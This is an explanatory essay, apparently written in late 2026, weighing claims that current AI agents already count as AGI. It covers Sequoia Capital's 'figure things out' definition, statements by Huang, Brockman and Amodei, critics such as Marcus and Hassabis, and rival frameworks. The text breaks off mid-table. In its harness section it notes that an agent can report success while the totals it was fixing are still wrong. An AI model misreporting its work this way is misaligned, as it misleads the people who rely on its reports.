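# Do current AI agents already meet a functional definition of AGI in specific domains?

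## The claim that AI agents are already functionally AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work. There is still dispute over how wide the range must be and which people the system must match. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase in a 1997 conference paper. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI laboratory DeepMind, came up with it independently. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that Legg and his collaborators wanted a term for systems that could handle many kinds of problems, because each learning program of the time could handle only one.

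In 2026 some investors and executives began to say that AGI, a goal for two decades, had arrived. The most developed version of their claim is that agents built on existing models can now do much of the planning, analysis, coding and research that organisations pay people to do, and that this practical ability is enough to count as AGI.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, usually text, into an output. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are both models. On its own, a model only produces output. For example, it can write a command to delete a file, but it cannot run that command.

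The harness is the software that turns a model's output into action. It supplies tools (a web search, a code editor, a spreadsheet), carries out the actions the model specifies, stores notes from earlier work, adds standing instructions and runs checks. An agent is a model running in a loop inside the harness. It acts through the tools, receives the results and picks the next step, whereas a plain chatbot answers and then waits for the user.

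For example, a shop owner might tell a coding agent that the totals on her website sometimes come out a cent too high. Fixing this is the agent's goal. The harness gives the model her message, its instructions and a list of tools, and the model writes a plan to find where the code sets the tax rate, which may be out of date, and correct it. The model then makes a tool call, a short structured request to search the site's files for the word "tax". The harness runs the search and adds the result, the matching lines, to the model's input. The rate is right, but the code rounds the tax on every item before adding it up, so the model revises its plan and calls a tool to make a different edit.

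The loop then repeats. The agent makes the edit, runs the shop's tests and, if one fails, may edit again. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer instead of a tool call, when the harness reaches a limit on time or money, or when someone interrupts. The final answer is just another model output, so an agent can report success when the totals are still wrong.

### Sequoia's case

The fullest argument for calling such agents AGI is *2026: This is AGI*, a January 2026 essay from the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Its writers, who state that they are investors, once asked leading researchers how they defined AGI. Each researcher had their own definition but said they would know AGI when they saw it. The writers define AGI as "the ability to figure things out", and call this a functional definition because it concerns what a system achieves, not how. They concede that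 it is too imprecise to settle any philosophical debate.

The investors say that a person who can figure things out has some knowledge to start from, can reason over it, and can iterate towards an answer. They match each of these to a development in AI. Knowledge comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Pre-training powered ChatGPT in 2022. Reasoning comes from inference-time compute, which lets a model work longer on a question before it answers, and which arrived with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Iteration comes from long-horizon agents, which can keep working on a task through many iterations. The investors cite Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and its rivals, which they say crossed a threshold in the few weeks before they wrote.

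That last step depends on two kinds of engineering. AI laboratories use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to stay on track for longer. Companies that build products on the models instead design the harness to work around known weaknesses. For example, a model can take in only so much text at once, so a harness may replace the long record of a job with a short summary, a step engineers call compaction.

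Sequoia Capital illustrates what it means to figure things out with a story about hiring. The founder of a start-up asks an agent to find someone to run relations with outside developers, who must be technical enough for senior engineers to respect and also enjoy being on Twitter. The agent searches LinkedIn for the obvious job titles at competing companies and gets hundreds of profiles, but it can tell little from them about who is good at the work. So it turns to YouTube, finds more than 50 conference speakers and keeps those whose talks drew a strong response. It checks them against Twitter, where half have dormant accounts or only repost their employer's articles, and about a dozen have a real following. The agent then looks for people who have posted less in the past three months, on the theory that they may be losing interest in their jobs, and three names remain. One has just taken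 a new post and another has just raised money for their own company. The third works at a firm that recently laid off marketing staff, and she has spoken on the start-up's own subject. The agent drafts her an email suggesting a casual conversation, completing the whole job in 31 minutes.

This example illustrates the loop very well, because the agent drops job titles when they prove uninformative and finds a better signal without anyone telling it to. But it is thin evidence. The essay has no names and no log of the run, and it ends before a recruiter would find out whether the work was any good. Readers don't learn whether the woman replied, or whether she was thinking of leaving or had been on holiday. A shortlist of one is fine if she is the right candidate, but otherwise the founder has no one else to contact.

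The investors admit that agents "hallucinate" (state falsehoods as fact), lose track of context and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach, but consider these faults increasingly fixable. Near the end, they make a larger admission, that in January 2026 an agent could "probably work reliably for ~30 minutes". This is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that generally intelligent people work on their own for hours at a time and that agents do the same. Perhaps they mean that agents can run for hours but should be trusted only for the first half hour. In that case, agents match people in stamina but not in the reliability that employers pay for.

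Much of the confidence in Sequoia Capital's essay comes from a trend reported by METR, a research organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. METR had found that this length was doubling about every seven months. Sequoia extends the trend to predict that agents will reliably do a full day of a human expert's work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037. The trend can support a prediction about future agents, but it doesn't show that "AGI is here, now" was true when the essay was written.

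The essay lists products that it says one can already "hire": Harvey as a law associate, XBOW as a computer security tester, and Juicebox as a recruiter. It gives no test results for any of them, and ends by advising founders on how to package and sell the work of agents. A venture firm benefits when founders build companies on the newest technology and buyers believe in it, so readers have reason to ask for test results.

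A second investor, Pete Flint, a partner at the venture firm NFX, proposes a looser definition in *Functional AGI is Already Here*. He says AGI arrives when people stop auditing the intelligence and start relying on it, much as they open Google Maps instead of asking for directions. But nobody considers Google Maps a general intelligence, so reliance isn't enough to define AGI. Flint's test measures users' trust, and users may trust a system that is often wrong. The ability to figure things out is at least a property of the system, so one can look for it there.

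### The argument in four premises

Sequoia Capital's essay is a piece of persuasion and does not set out its steps. Written out, the argument needs these premises:

1. What matters about an intelligent system is that it gets things done; how it does so is of less concern.
2. Getting things done takes knowledge, reasoning and iteration, and a system that has all three can do it.
3. Coding agents now have all three.
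4. What these agents do in coding carries over to other work in organisations.

From these it follows that agents built on today's models are AGI in the functional sense.

Premise 1 is partly a choice about how to use a word, which no experiment can refute, though evidence could show it to be a bad choice. Suppose two agents do equally well on every task in a trial, but one fails when the customer changes the file format because it had relied on a shortcut. How the agent works would then matter a great deal even to someone who only wants things done, because it would help them predict where the agent will fail next. Similarly, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the current approach to AI, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on the day of Astra's launch, that without a clearer idea of what was inside the system he felt less confident about what it could and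 could not do.

Premise 2 has a logical problem. The essay says that a person or an AI who can figure things out has the three ingredients, but the argument needs the reverse, that whoever has the three can figure things out. This fails if some further ingredient is missing. One candidate is continual learning, which Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, named among the unsolved problems in an April interview, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He said that people learn from new experience and apply it later, while a model does not automatically update what it knows. A recruiter in her second year at a firm knows which managers exaggerate and which candidates the firm failed to hire. An agent starts each job with the same model it had last time, plus any notes its harness has kept. Premise 2 would be doubtful if agents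 turned out to be no better at a client's hundredth task than at the first, on work where people improve steadily, but it would survive this objection if good notes let agents improve as much as people do.

The weak point of premise 3 is iteration. An agent that tries the same failed repair five times, or declares broken code finished, goes through the loop without making progress. Human help can also hide this failure. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model did the job, but Halperin told Roytburg that he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". This single anecdote about a household chore is no better as proof than the recruiting story, but it does include the human time spent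 on the task, which the recruiting story omits. If coding agents mostly finish their tasks because programmers keep correcting them, the programmers are doing part of the iterating.

The date in premise 3 is also open to question. At an Amazon conference on 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people used models for some coding at the start of the year, but that building entire applications with them had not become mainstream, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Altman was describing use, which can lag well behind ability, so his remark does not contradict the investors. But it suggests that few people outside the industry had yet noticed the threshold the investors saw in January.

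The argument depends most on premise 4, which also has the least support, only one story and a list of products. Coding suits agents unusually well because code runs or crashes and tests pass or fail within seconds, so the agent gets a result it can use at each turn of the loop. A recruiter, by contrast, may wait a year to learn whether a hire was a good one. On launch day Marcus guessed that Astra would do best in "verifiable domains", where someone can check the answer, and would have plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. One could test the premise by giving the same agent coding tasks and, say, purchasing or market-analysis tasks that take skilled people the same number of hours, then comparing the results. A larger gap would be stronger evidence against carry-over.

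If premise 4 fails and the other three stand, the argument does not collapse. It shrinks to a claim about coding alone.

### Who says AGI is here

Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, made a similarly limited claim in January 2026. She told CNBC that AGI had once been a useful way to ask when AI would be as capable as a human, and that "by some definitions of that, we've already surpassed that". As an example, she said Claude could write software at a level comparable to many of Anthropic's own engineers. She added that Claude still could not do many things that people can, and took this mismatch as a sign that the concept of AGI was out of date, according to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). Like everyone else in this chronology, Amodei has a product to sell, but she named a kind of work and a group of people to compare with, so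 an outsider could in principle check her claim.

In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, then noted that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 agents building Nvidia at zero percent, as Kahn reported. His claim therefore covered a company that might not last, but not one like Nvidia. Six months later, there was still no example of even the short-lived kind. The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg in September that "it's a hypothetical" until someone sees a billion-dollar business that one person has built with a model or an agent has built alone.

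The boldest statements came with the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, telling reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might look back on this model as the moment of AGI's creation. He emphasised the model's skill at operating a computer, from filling in forms to working through spreadsheets. In another interview he went further, saying that he personally thought "we're there". OpenAI's official launch posts kept to benchmark results and did not use the term "AGI", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

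Three days later Huang dropped the qualifications. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, and announced in the same post that 400,000 more of Nvidia's processors were about to come online. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had just called the town the birthplace of AGI. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, as The Next Web noted. Shortly before the post, Huang had said that AGI does not matter, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. This time he did not mention a billion-dollar company or offer any other test. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, criticises both Huang and Brockman in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) for not specifying a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

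Companies have said far less about AGI in documents that regulators can hold them to. In *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, Caporal searched the annual reports of 515 large American companies for AGI-related language, including the word "superintelligence". In the reports filed in 2026, 437 companies mentioned AI, but only Meta used AGI-related language. Most large companies file early in the year, well before Astra, so the count cannot show how their boards viewed the September claims.

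### Who denies it

Marcus replied to Huang on the day of the post, arguing that the Nvidia chief had offered neither a definition nor adequate evidence. He said Astra might meet one or two items on a list of ten that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports the reply and notes that the list is a proposal, not an agreed standard. The list is also demanding. One item is an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any educated adult could write, so a system could fail most of the list and still match ordinary professionals at their jobs. Marcus's stronger objection is that declaring the arrival of AGI without first defining it "muddies" the debate, a remark that Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) quotes in Spanish. This objection applies fully to Huang's claim in September, but less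 to Sequoia Capital, which did offer a definition, however loose. Marcus also grants that Astra has made important advances in programming, the one domain where the investors' case is strongest.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The investors could accept this without weakening their claim much, because they care about whether the work gets done. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. Taken strictly, her reason also rules out saying confidently that Astra is not AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzle benchmark Brockman had proudly cited, said that it was not claiming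 Astra is AGI.

Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, denies the claim only by implication. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that AGI was two to three years away, which would mean it had not arrived in September, but he did not address Astra. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) gives his standard as the full range of human cognitive abilities, which goes well beyond strong scores on narrow tests. In May, according to Tom's Guide, he described the agents available then as, in effect, a practice run for AGI. He and the investors could agree on everything an agent did and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Their dispute over continual learning, by contrast, is about what agents will be able to do at work.

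By the end of the year, OpenAI's leaders had moved on from the term AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may outstrip people, and wrote that they would rather never build it than lose control of it. The next day Altman predicted in a talk that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known in the universe, but Business Standard's account of the talk contains no claim that AGI had arrived. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Business Standard, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis at Google DeepMind, said that developing AGI remained the laboratory's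 guiding ambition, which suggests he did not think the laboratory already had it.

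## What a functional definition measures, and what other definitions measure

Sequoia Capital's investors call their definition of AGI functional because it concerns what a system achieves. But people in this debate use "functional" in at least three senses, and a system can satisfy one without satisfying the others. Suppose an analyst at a garden furniture company predicts every March how many tables it will sell from April to June, and the factory orders timber to match. This year, an AI agent makes the forecast instead.

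### Three senses of "functional"

A functional definition, in the output sense, names a set of tasks and a group of people. A system meets it if its results across those tasks are at least as good as theirs, regardless of how it works internally. If the analyst's forecasts miss by 8% on average and the agent's by 7%, over enough quarters to rule out chance, the agent passes on this task. One good quarter proves little, because the definition concerns an ability and a single result may be luck.

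In the economic sense, the agent is functional if it changes what the company earns or spends. Even an excellent forecast may change neither, for example if the company has already signed a timber contract for the whole year and can't act on the forecast. An agent that misses by 10% could still save money if it costs a few dollars, because the analyst takes a week to do the same job.

In the mental sense, the agent is functional if it does what the analyst's mind does. She remembers that she guessed too high last spring, and why. She has learned that the northern sales manager exaggerates, she notices that an order for 4,000 tables is probably a typing error, and she knows roughly how far to trust her own number. This sense is close to functionalism in the philosophy of mind, the view that something is a memory or a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of.

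A formula that adds 3% to last spring's sales might beat the analyst for years in a steady market. It would pass in the output sense on this one task and might save the company money, but it has none of her mental abilities. A bright new graduate has all those abilities but will probably forecast badly in their first quarter on the job.

Sequoia's essay uses more than one of these senses. It defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which is a definition by output. The three ingredients it offers to explain this ability (knowledge, reasoning and iteration) are mental functions, and its list of products one can "hire" is about economic effect. Evidence for one sense doesn't automatically count as evidence for the others. The output sense fits the investors' wording best and is also the easiest to test.

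### OpenAI's Charter

The best-known rival definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which METR quotes as defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is mostly a definition by output. It covers tasks that have economic value, but it judges a system by how well it performs them. The furniture forecast counts because someone pays for it, and the agent passes if it forecasts better than people do, even if the company never profits from the forecast. This definition is stricter than Sequoia's because the system has to outperform people, not just match them, and because "highly autonomous" seems to rule out an agent whose work the analyst has to keep correcting.

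The definition measures a share of work but leaves open how to count it. In an economy with ten kinds of work, agents might beat people at six that together earn 30% of all wages. Agents would then do most of the work counted by kind, but well under half counted by pay. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that it is just as unclear whether the system must beat the best person at each task, a random person or the average person. They also describe a more exact proposal from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" if it performs a job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would announce "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, once agents could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This specifies how to count the work, but an employer's decision to hire an agent is a weaker check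 than the agent's performance over a year in the job.

According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan discuss, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft required OpenAI's products to generate $100 billion in profit before anyone could declare AGI. Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's work once that happened, so the definition determined who got the money. Fletcher and Khan worry that such an economic threshold rewards postponing the declaration and being vague about what systems can do. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI created the opposite incentive, since it included the claim that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI.

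The most recent explicit verdict on the Charter definition comes from a blog post, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written in the months before Astra. Todd judges that AI has clearly not met the definition, because meeting it would require people to prefer hiring the AI over a person for almost any job. "Almost any" is stricter than the Charter's "most", which requires only a little more than half. But even half is a long way off if physical work such as nursing, cooking and building counts, as the Charter's wording seems to allow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a definition meant to settle disputes has to let independent evaluators decide whether a system meets it, and the Charter gives evaluators no list of tasks to work from.

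The researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, work with a close relative of the Charter's definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, require systems to do most economically valuable work "at or above human level", so a tie is enough. They also treat technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate targets for a forecast, which keeps the output sense apart from the economic one. (They disclose that language models wrote most of the first draft, under human direction.)

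### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

Google DeepMind has published two frameworks, and Legg is an author of both. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the framework's principles, which include "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes" and "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". The framework is therefore functional in the output sense but deliberately not in the economic sense. If the agent can forecast table sales, that ability counts even if the company's lawyers forbid its use.

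The performance levels are based on percentiles of skilled adults. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. "Emerging", the level below Competent, means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. If the furniture agent outperforms 92 of every 100 professional forecasters but can do nothing else, it is Expert *narrow* AI. To be Competent AGI, it would need to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.

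The framework initially rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI", and Todd reports that a 2025 update left current systems at that level. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead summarizes the verdict as "Competent" narrow AI. The two ratings don't necessarily conflict, because the framework rates a system's narrow and general abilities separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also report that the framework puts systems from about 2024 at "Emerging AGI". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the framework has only two grades of generality and propose five, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are. With two grades, the formula that adds 3% and an agent that could run a whole finance department would both count as narrow.

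The second framework, from March 2026, is about the mental sense. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these at once. The framework is neutral about mechanism, so a system counts as having memory if it can store information and retrieve it later, whether or not anything in it resembles a brain. AGI in the mental sense can therefore also be judged by results, but the results come from tests of separate faculties instead of from finished work.

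In their procedure, evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty, ideally from private sets that cannot have been in its training data. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten resulting percentiles form a profile, which Burnell and colleagues do not reduce to a single number. They argue that a system well below people on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

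The two frameworks are easy to confuse because they compare agents with different groups of people. Outperforming half of all adults with a secondary education is much easier than outperforming half of all professional forecasters. An agent could be above the median for those adults on all ten faculties and still be worse than the furniture company's analyst.

So far the taxonomy has produced no results for any real system. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems because good tests do not yet exist for several faculties. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It is also unclear what a low score would mean for a system's performance at work. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that cannot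 plan will struggle with long tasks, but they say that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links and that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual work.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do give a number. Their long list of authors includes Marcus, the critic of Huang's claim. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points, and an AI that earns all 100 is an AGI. The scores for two OpenAI models were:

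| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
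| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information and keep it. One sample task is to format a balance sheet to match a new standard "discussed this week". The furniture agent fails at this kind of task if someone tells it on Monday that returned tables no longer count as sales and it counts them again on Thursday.

A model that scores zero on memory storage can reach at most 90, because the other nine areas are worth ten points each. With perfect memory storage and no other change, GPT-5 would have scored only 67. Missing memory therefore lowers the total no more than losing ten points across other abilities, such as speed and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this is misleading. They write that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and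 they compare a mind to an engine, which its weakest parts hold back.

But in a sum, a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another, whereas a strong part in an engine can't make up for a weak one. Using the lowest of the ten scores as the overall result would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, hiding two years of obvious progress. No single number summarizes the ten scores well, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing them alongside the total.

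The 57% is also out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a score for Astra or any other 2026 model. Todd guesses GPT-5.4, a model from earlier in the year, would do better inside an agent's harness, especially on memory, but he doubts it would reach 100%. The test is a set of task descriptions that people grade by hand, so anyone could produce a newer estimate, though two graders might disagree.

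Todd's guess about harnesses bears on a dispute over whether they can make up for a model's missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when developers try to do this by giving the model a very long record of past work or letting it search a database. They say this creates a brittle illusion of generality and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone who judges by output would reply that it doesn't matter to the factory where the memory is stored if the agent's notes keep the returned tables out of the forecast all year. This part of the disagreement can be tested by checking whether the notes still work in week six.

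### Skill and the speed of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. He rejects the idea that skill itself measures intelligence. Roughly, a system rates higher the more skill it reaches, the further the new tasks are from what it already knows, and the less built-in knowledge and experience it needs.

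Suppose the furniture company starts selling hammocks. One agent predicts hammock sales to within 8% after seeing four quarters of data. Another reaches the same accuracy only after its developers have trained it on the records of 5,000 hammock sellers. Their output is equally accurate, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure because it needed much less experience to reach the same skill. He argues that unlimited experience or unlimited built-in knowledge can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks while leaving it almost unable to handle a new one.

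The foundation's puzzle benchmarks apply this idea. The current one, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. The foundation came closest to a verdict in September, when it said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

Chollet identifies learning efficiency as something the output sense leaves out, but it may not be the whole of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, argues that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it. An employer might value an analyst who took twenty years to become excellent more this quarter than a quick learner who started in February, although the quick learner has an advantage when the company changes what it sells.

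### The case for judging by results

The furniture company judged its analyst by her forecasts, without examining her brain. Employers judge everyone they pay this way, and it seems unfair to ask more of a machine. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to intelligence in general. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they propose three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues find that the best language models meet the lower two tiers and conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines exist,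 as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports.

The comparison with colleagues is only partly persuasive. An employer who hires someone who has passed an accounting exam also expects her to remember instructions overnight, ask when something is unclear and keep payroll data confidential. The exam tests none of this, but the employer can infer it from long experience with people who pass such exams. Employers have no comparable experience with agents, whose abilities are much more uneven, so a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence of whether an agent will remember on Thursday what it heard on Monday. It is fair to judge agents by results, but the results have to cover abilities that an employer would take for granted in a person.

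General intelligence also differs from AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, criticizes Chen and colleagues for switching from one term to the other. Most of the definitions above require AGI to reach some human level across a wide range of tasks, and a system can have fairly general intelligence without reaching that level.

### Memorised patterns

Critics of judging by results, such as Chollet, object that a system can do well on familiar tasks by reproducing patterns from its training, without being able to cope with anything new. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which defends the view that AGI is impossible, uses recent audits of test methods to argue that rising benchmark scores do not show growing general ability. The audits could be right about the scores even if AGI is possible. Sarma and colleagues, who do not claim that AGI is impossible,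 report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release and that questions from widely used benchmarks have turned up in training data.

A functionalist can answer that the fault lies with the tests. If the definition covers all forecasts of a certain kind, including those for unfamiliar products and bad years, then a system that only repeats old patterns does not meet it, and a test that such a system passes is a poor sample of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or replacing them with similar ones. Testing the agent on a real forecast is better still, because it cannot have memorised next quarter's sales. The agent may still rely on a memorised pattern, such as people buying tables when the weather turns warm, but the analyst relies on such patterns too.

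This answer successfully defends the definition, but it means the functionalist can no longer point to high scores on famous public tests. A system's inner workings also remain relevant. Even when they are not part of the definition, they can be evidence about the system's future results, as with the agent whose shortcut failed when the customer changed the file format.

### Economic value

The other main objection is that economic value is not a property of a mind. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which has earned billions but is not generally intelligent. Fletcher and Khan make the same point with Excel, which performs complex financial calculations faster than any accountant, but nobody calls it AGI. The same sales forecast may save one company a fortune and be useless to another whose warehouse is already full, even though the agent that wrote it is equally intelligent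 in both cases.

This objection seems decisive against the $100 billion threshold, because a company can reach a profit target by raising prices or selling advertisements. But a functionalist who judges by output can accept the whole objection, and so can OpenAI under its Charter, where economic value only determines which tasks count. People pay for work they want done, so pay is a rough guide to which abilities matter outside a laboratory. It is not a neutral guide, though, because it gives great weight to corporate law and none to raising one's own children.

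Economic value is also an unreliable measure because automation changes it. If agents took over all sales forecasting, the price of a forecast would collapse and forecasting would no longer count as economically valuable work. Agents could take over one kind of work after another without ever doing most of the work people still pay for. An evaluator can avoid this problem by fixing the list of tasks and their weights at a date before agents did any of the work.

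## Whether intelligence can be general within one domain

If the investors' argument applies only to coding, it amounts to a claim that agents are AGI in one domain. This can sound like a contradiction, because "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which does only one kind of thing. In February 2026 a programmer announced online that AGI had arrived, largely because of how much coding he could hand over to that month's new models. One reader replied that the term means something only if AGI has no exceptions. By that standard, a system that does three important things very well is a good narrow system, and calling it AGI adds no information.

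Most people use "AGI" to mean intelligence that is general across domains. But "general" often refers to breadth within a single field. A general practitioner treats rashes, migraines and sprained ankles, but works only in medicine. An agent can be general within coding in the same way. "AGI in coding" is still a poor name for this, because people will take it as a claim about other domains too.

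### Breadth and adaptability

The G in AGI usually refers to breadth across domains. An agent has it if it can draft a lease, work out why a boiler keeps cutting out and plan a wedding. Breadth within a domain is the range of tasks an agent can do in one field, such as finding bugs, designing a database and reviewing a colleague's code. Adaptability is the ability to cope with a task that neither the agent's developers nor its training prepared it for. The entry *general intelligence* on the forum LessWrong illustrates adaptability by contrasting bees and beavers, which build hives and dams by instinct, with a person, who can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb inside.

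As Chollet argued, a system can be broad without being adaptable. A company could write 500 separate programs for 500 office tasks and put them behind one menu. The resulting system would be very broad, but it would fail at any task outside those 500.

A chess engine can choose a strong move in any legal position, including positions that nobody has ever reached. But it only chooses moves. It can't explain a loss to a nine-year-old, and if a tournament let pawns move backwards, a programmer would have to change the engine before it could play. A club player would adapt in a minute, though she might play badly at first.

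AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. It works on proteins whose shape nobody has measured, so it can't be looking up the answers. But like the chess engine, it handles new examples of only one kind of task. To predict how proteins bind to DNA as well, DeepMind's researchers had to build a new version.

A system can be general within a domain only if the domain contains tasks that differ in kind. Without that requirement, both systems could be called general by defining the domain narrowly enough. The chess engine would be general at choosing chess moves, but a pocket calculator would also be general at arithmetic, so the label would not be useful.

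An accountant who looks after three bakeries easily counts as general within her domain. She runs the payroll, files the tax returns and notices that one shop's takings dip whenever the same assistant closes up. When the government changes the tax on takeaway food, she reads the new rules and applies them. Much of this depends on abilities that aren't specific to accounting, such as reading closely and sensing when someone is embarrassed about money. An agent that was fully general within accounting would therefore already have a good part of what people mean by general intelligence, and the same is true of most occupations.

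Suppose the bakeries ask a coding agent to change their ordering program. The program is private, so the agent is unlikely to have seen it in training. It has to work out that every order placed after 4 p.m. carries the next day's date because the flour supplier's lorry leaves at four. This takes some adaptability, though less if the program is ordinary code in a common language. Coding also contains many kinds of task, so the coding agent, unlike the chess engine and AlphaFold, is at least a candidate for being general within its domain. Whether it is general depends on how many kinds of coding task it can finish and how unusual the code can be before it fails.

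### Grading generality

The scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* avoids a yes-or-no answer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place four real systems on its five grades, which start above a zero level:

| Level | What the agent can do | Systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | |
| G.1 | Master one task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to similar ones | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
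| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
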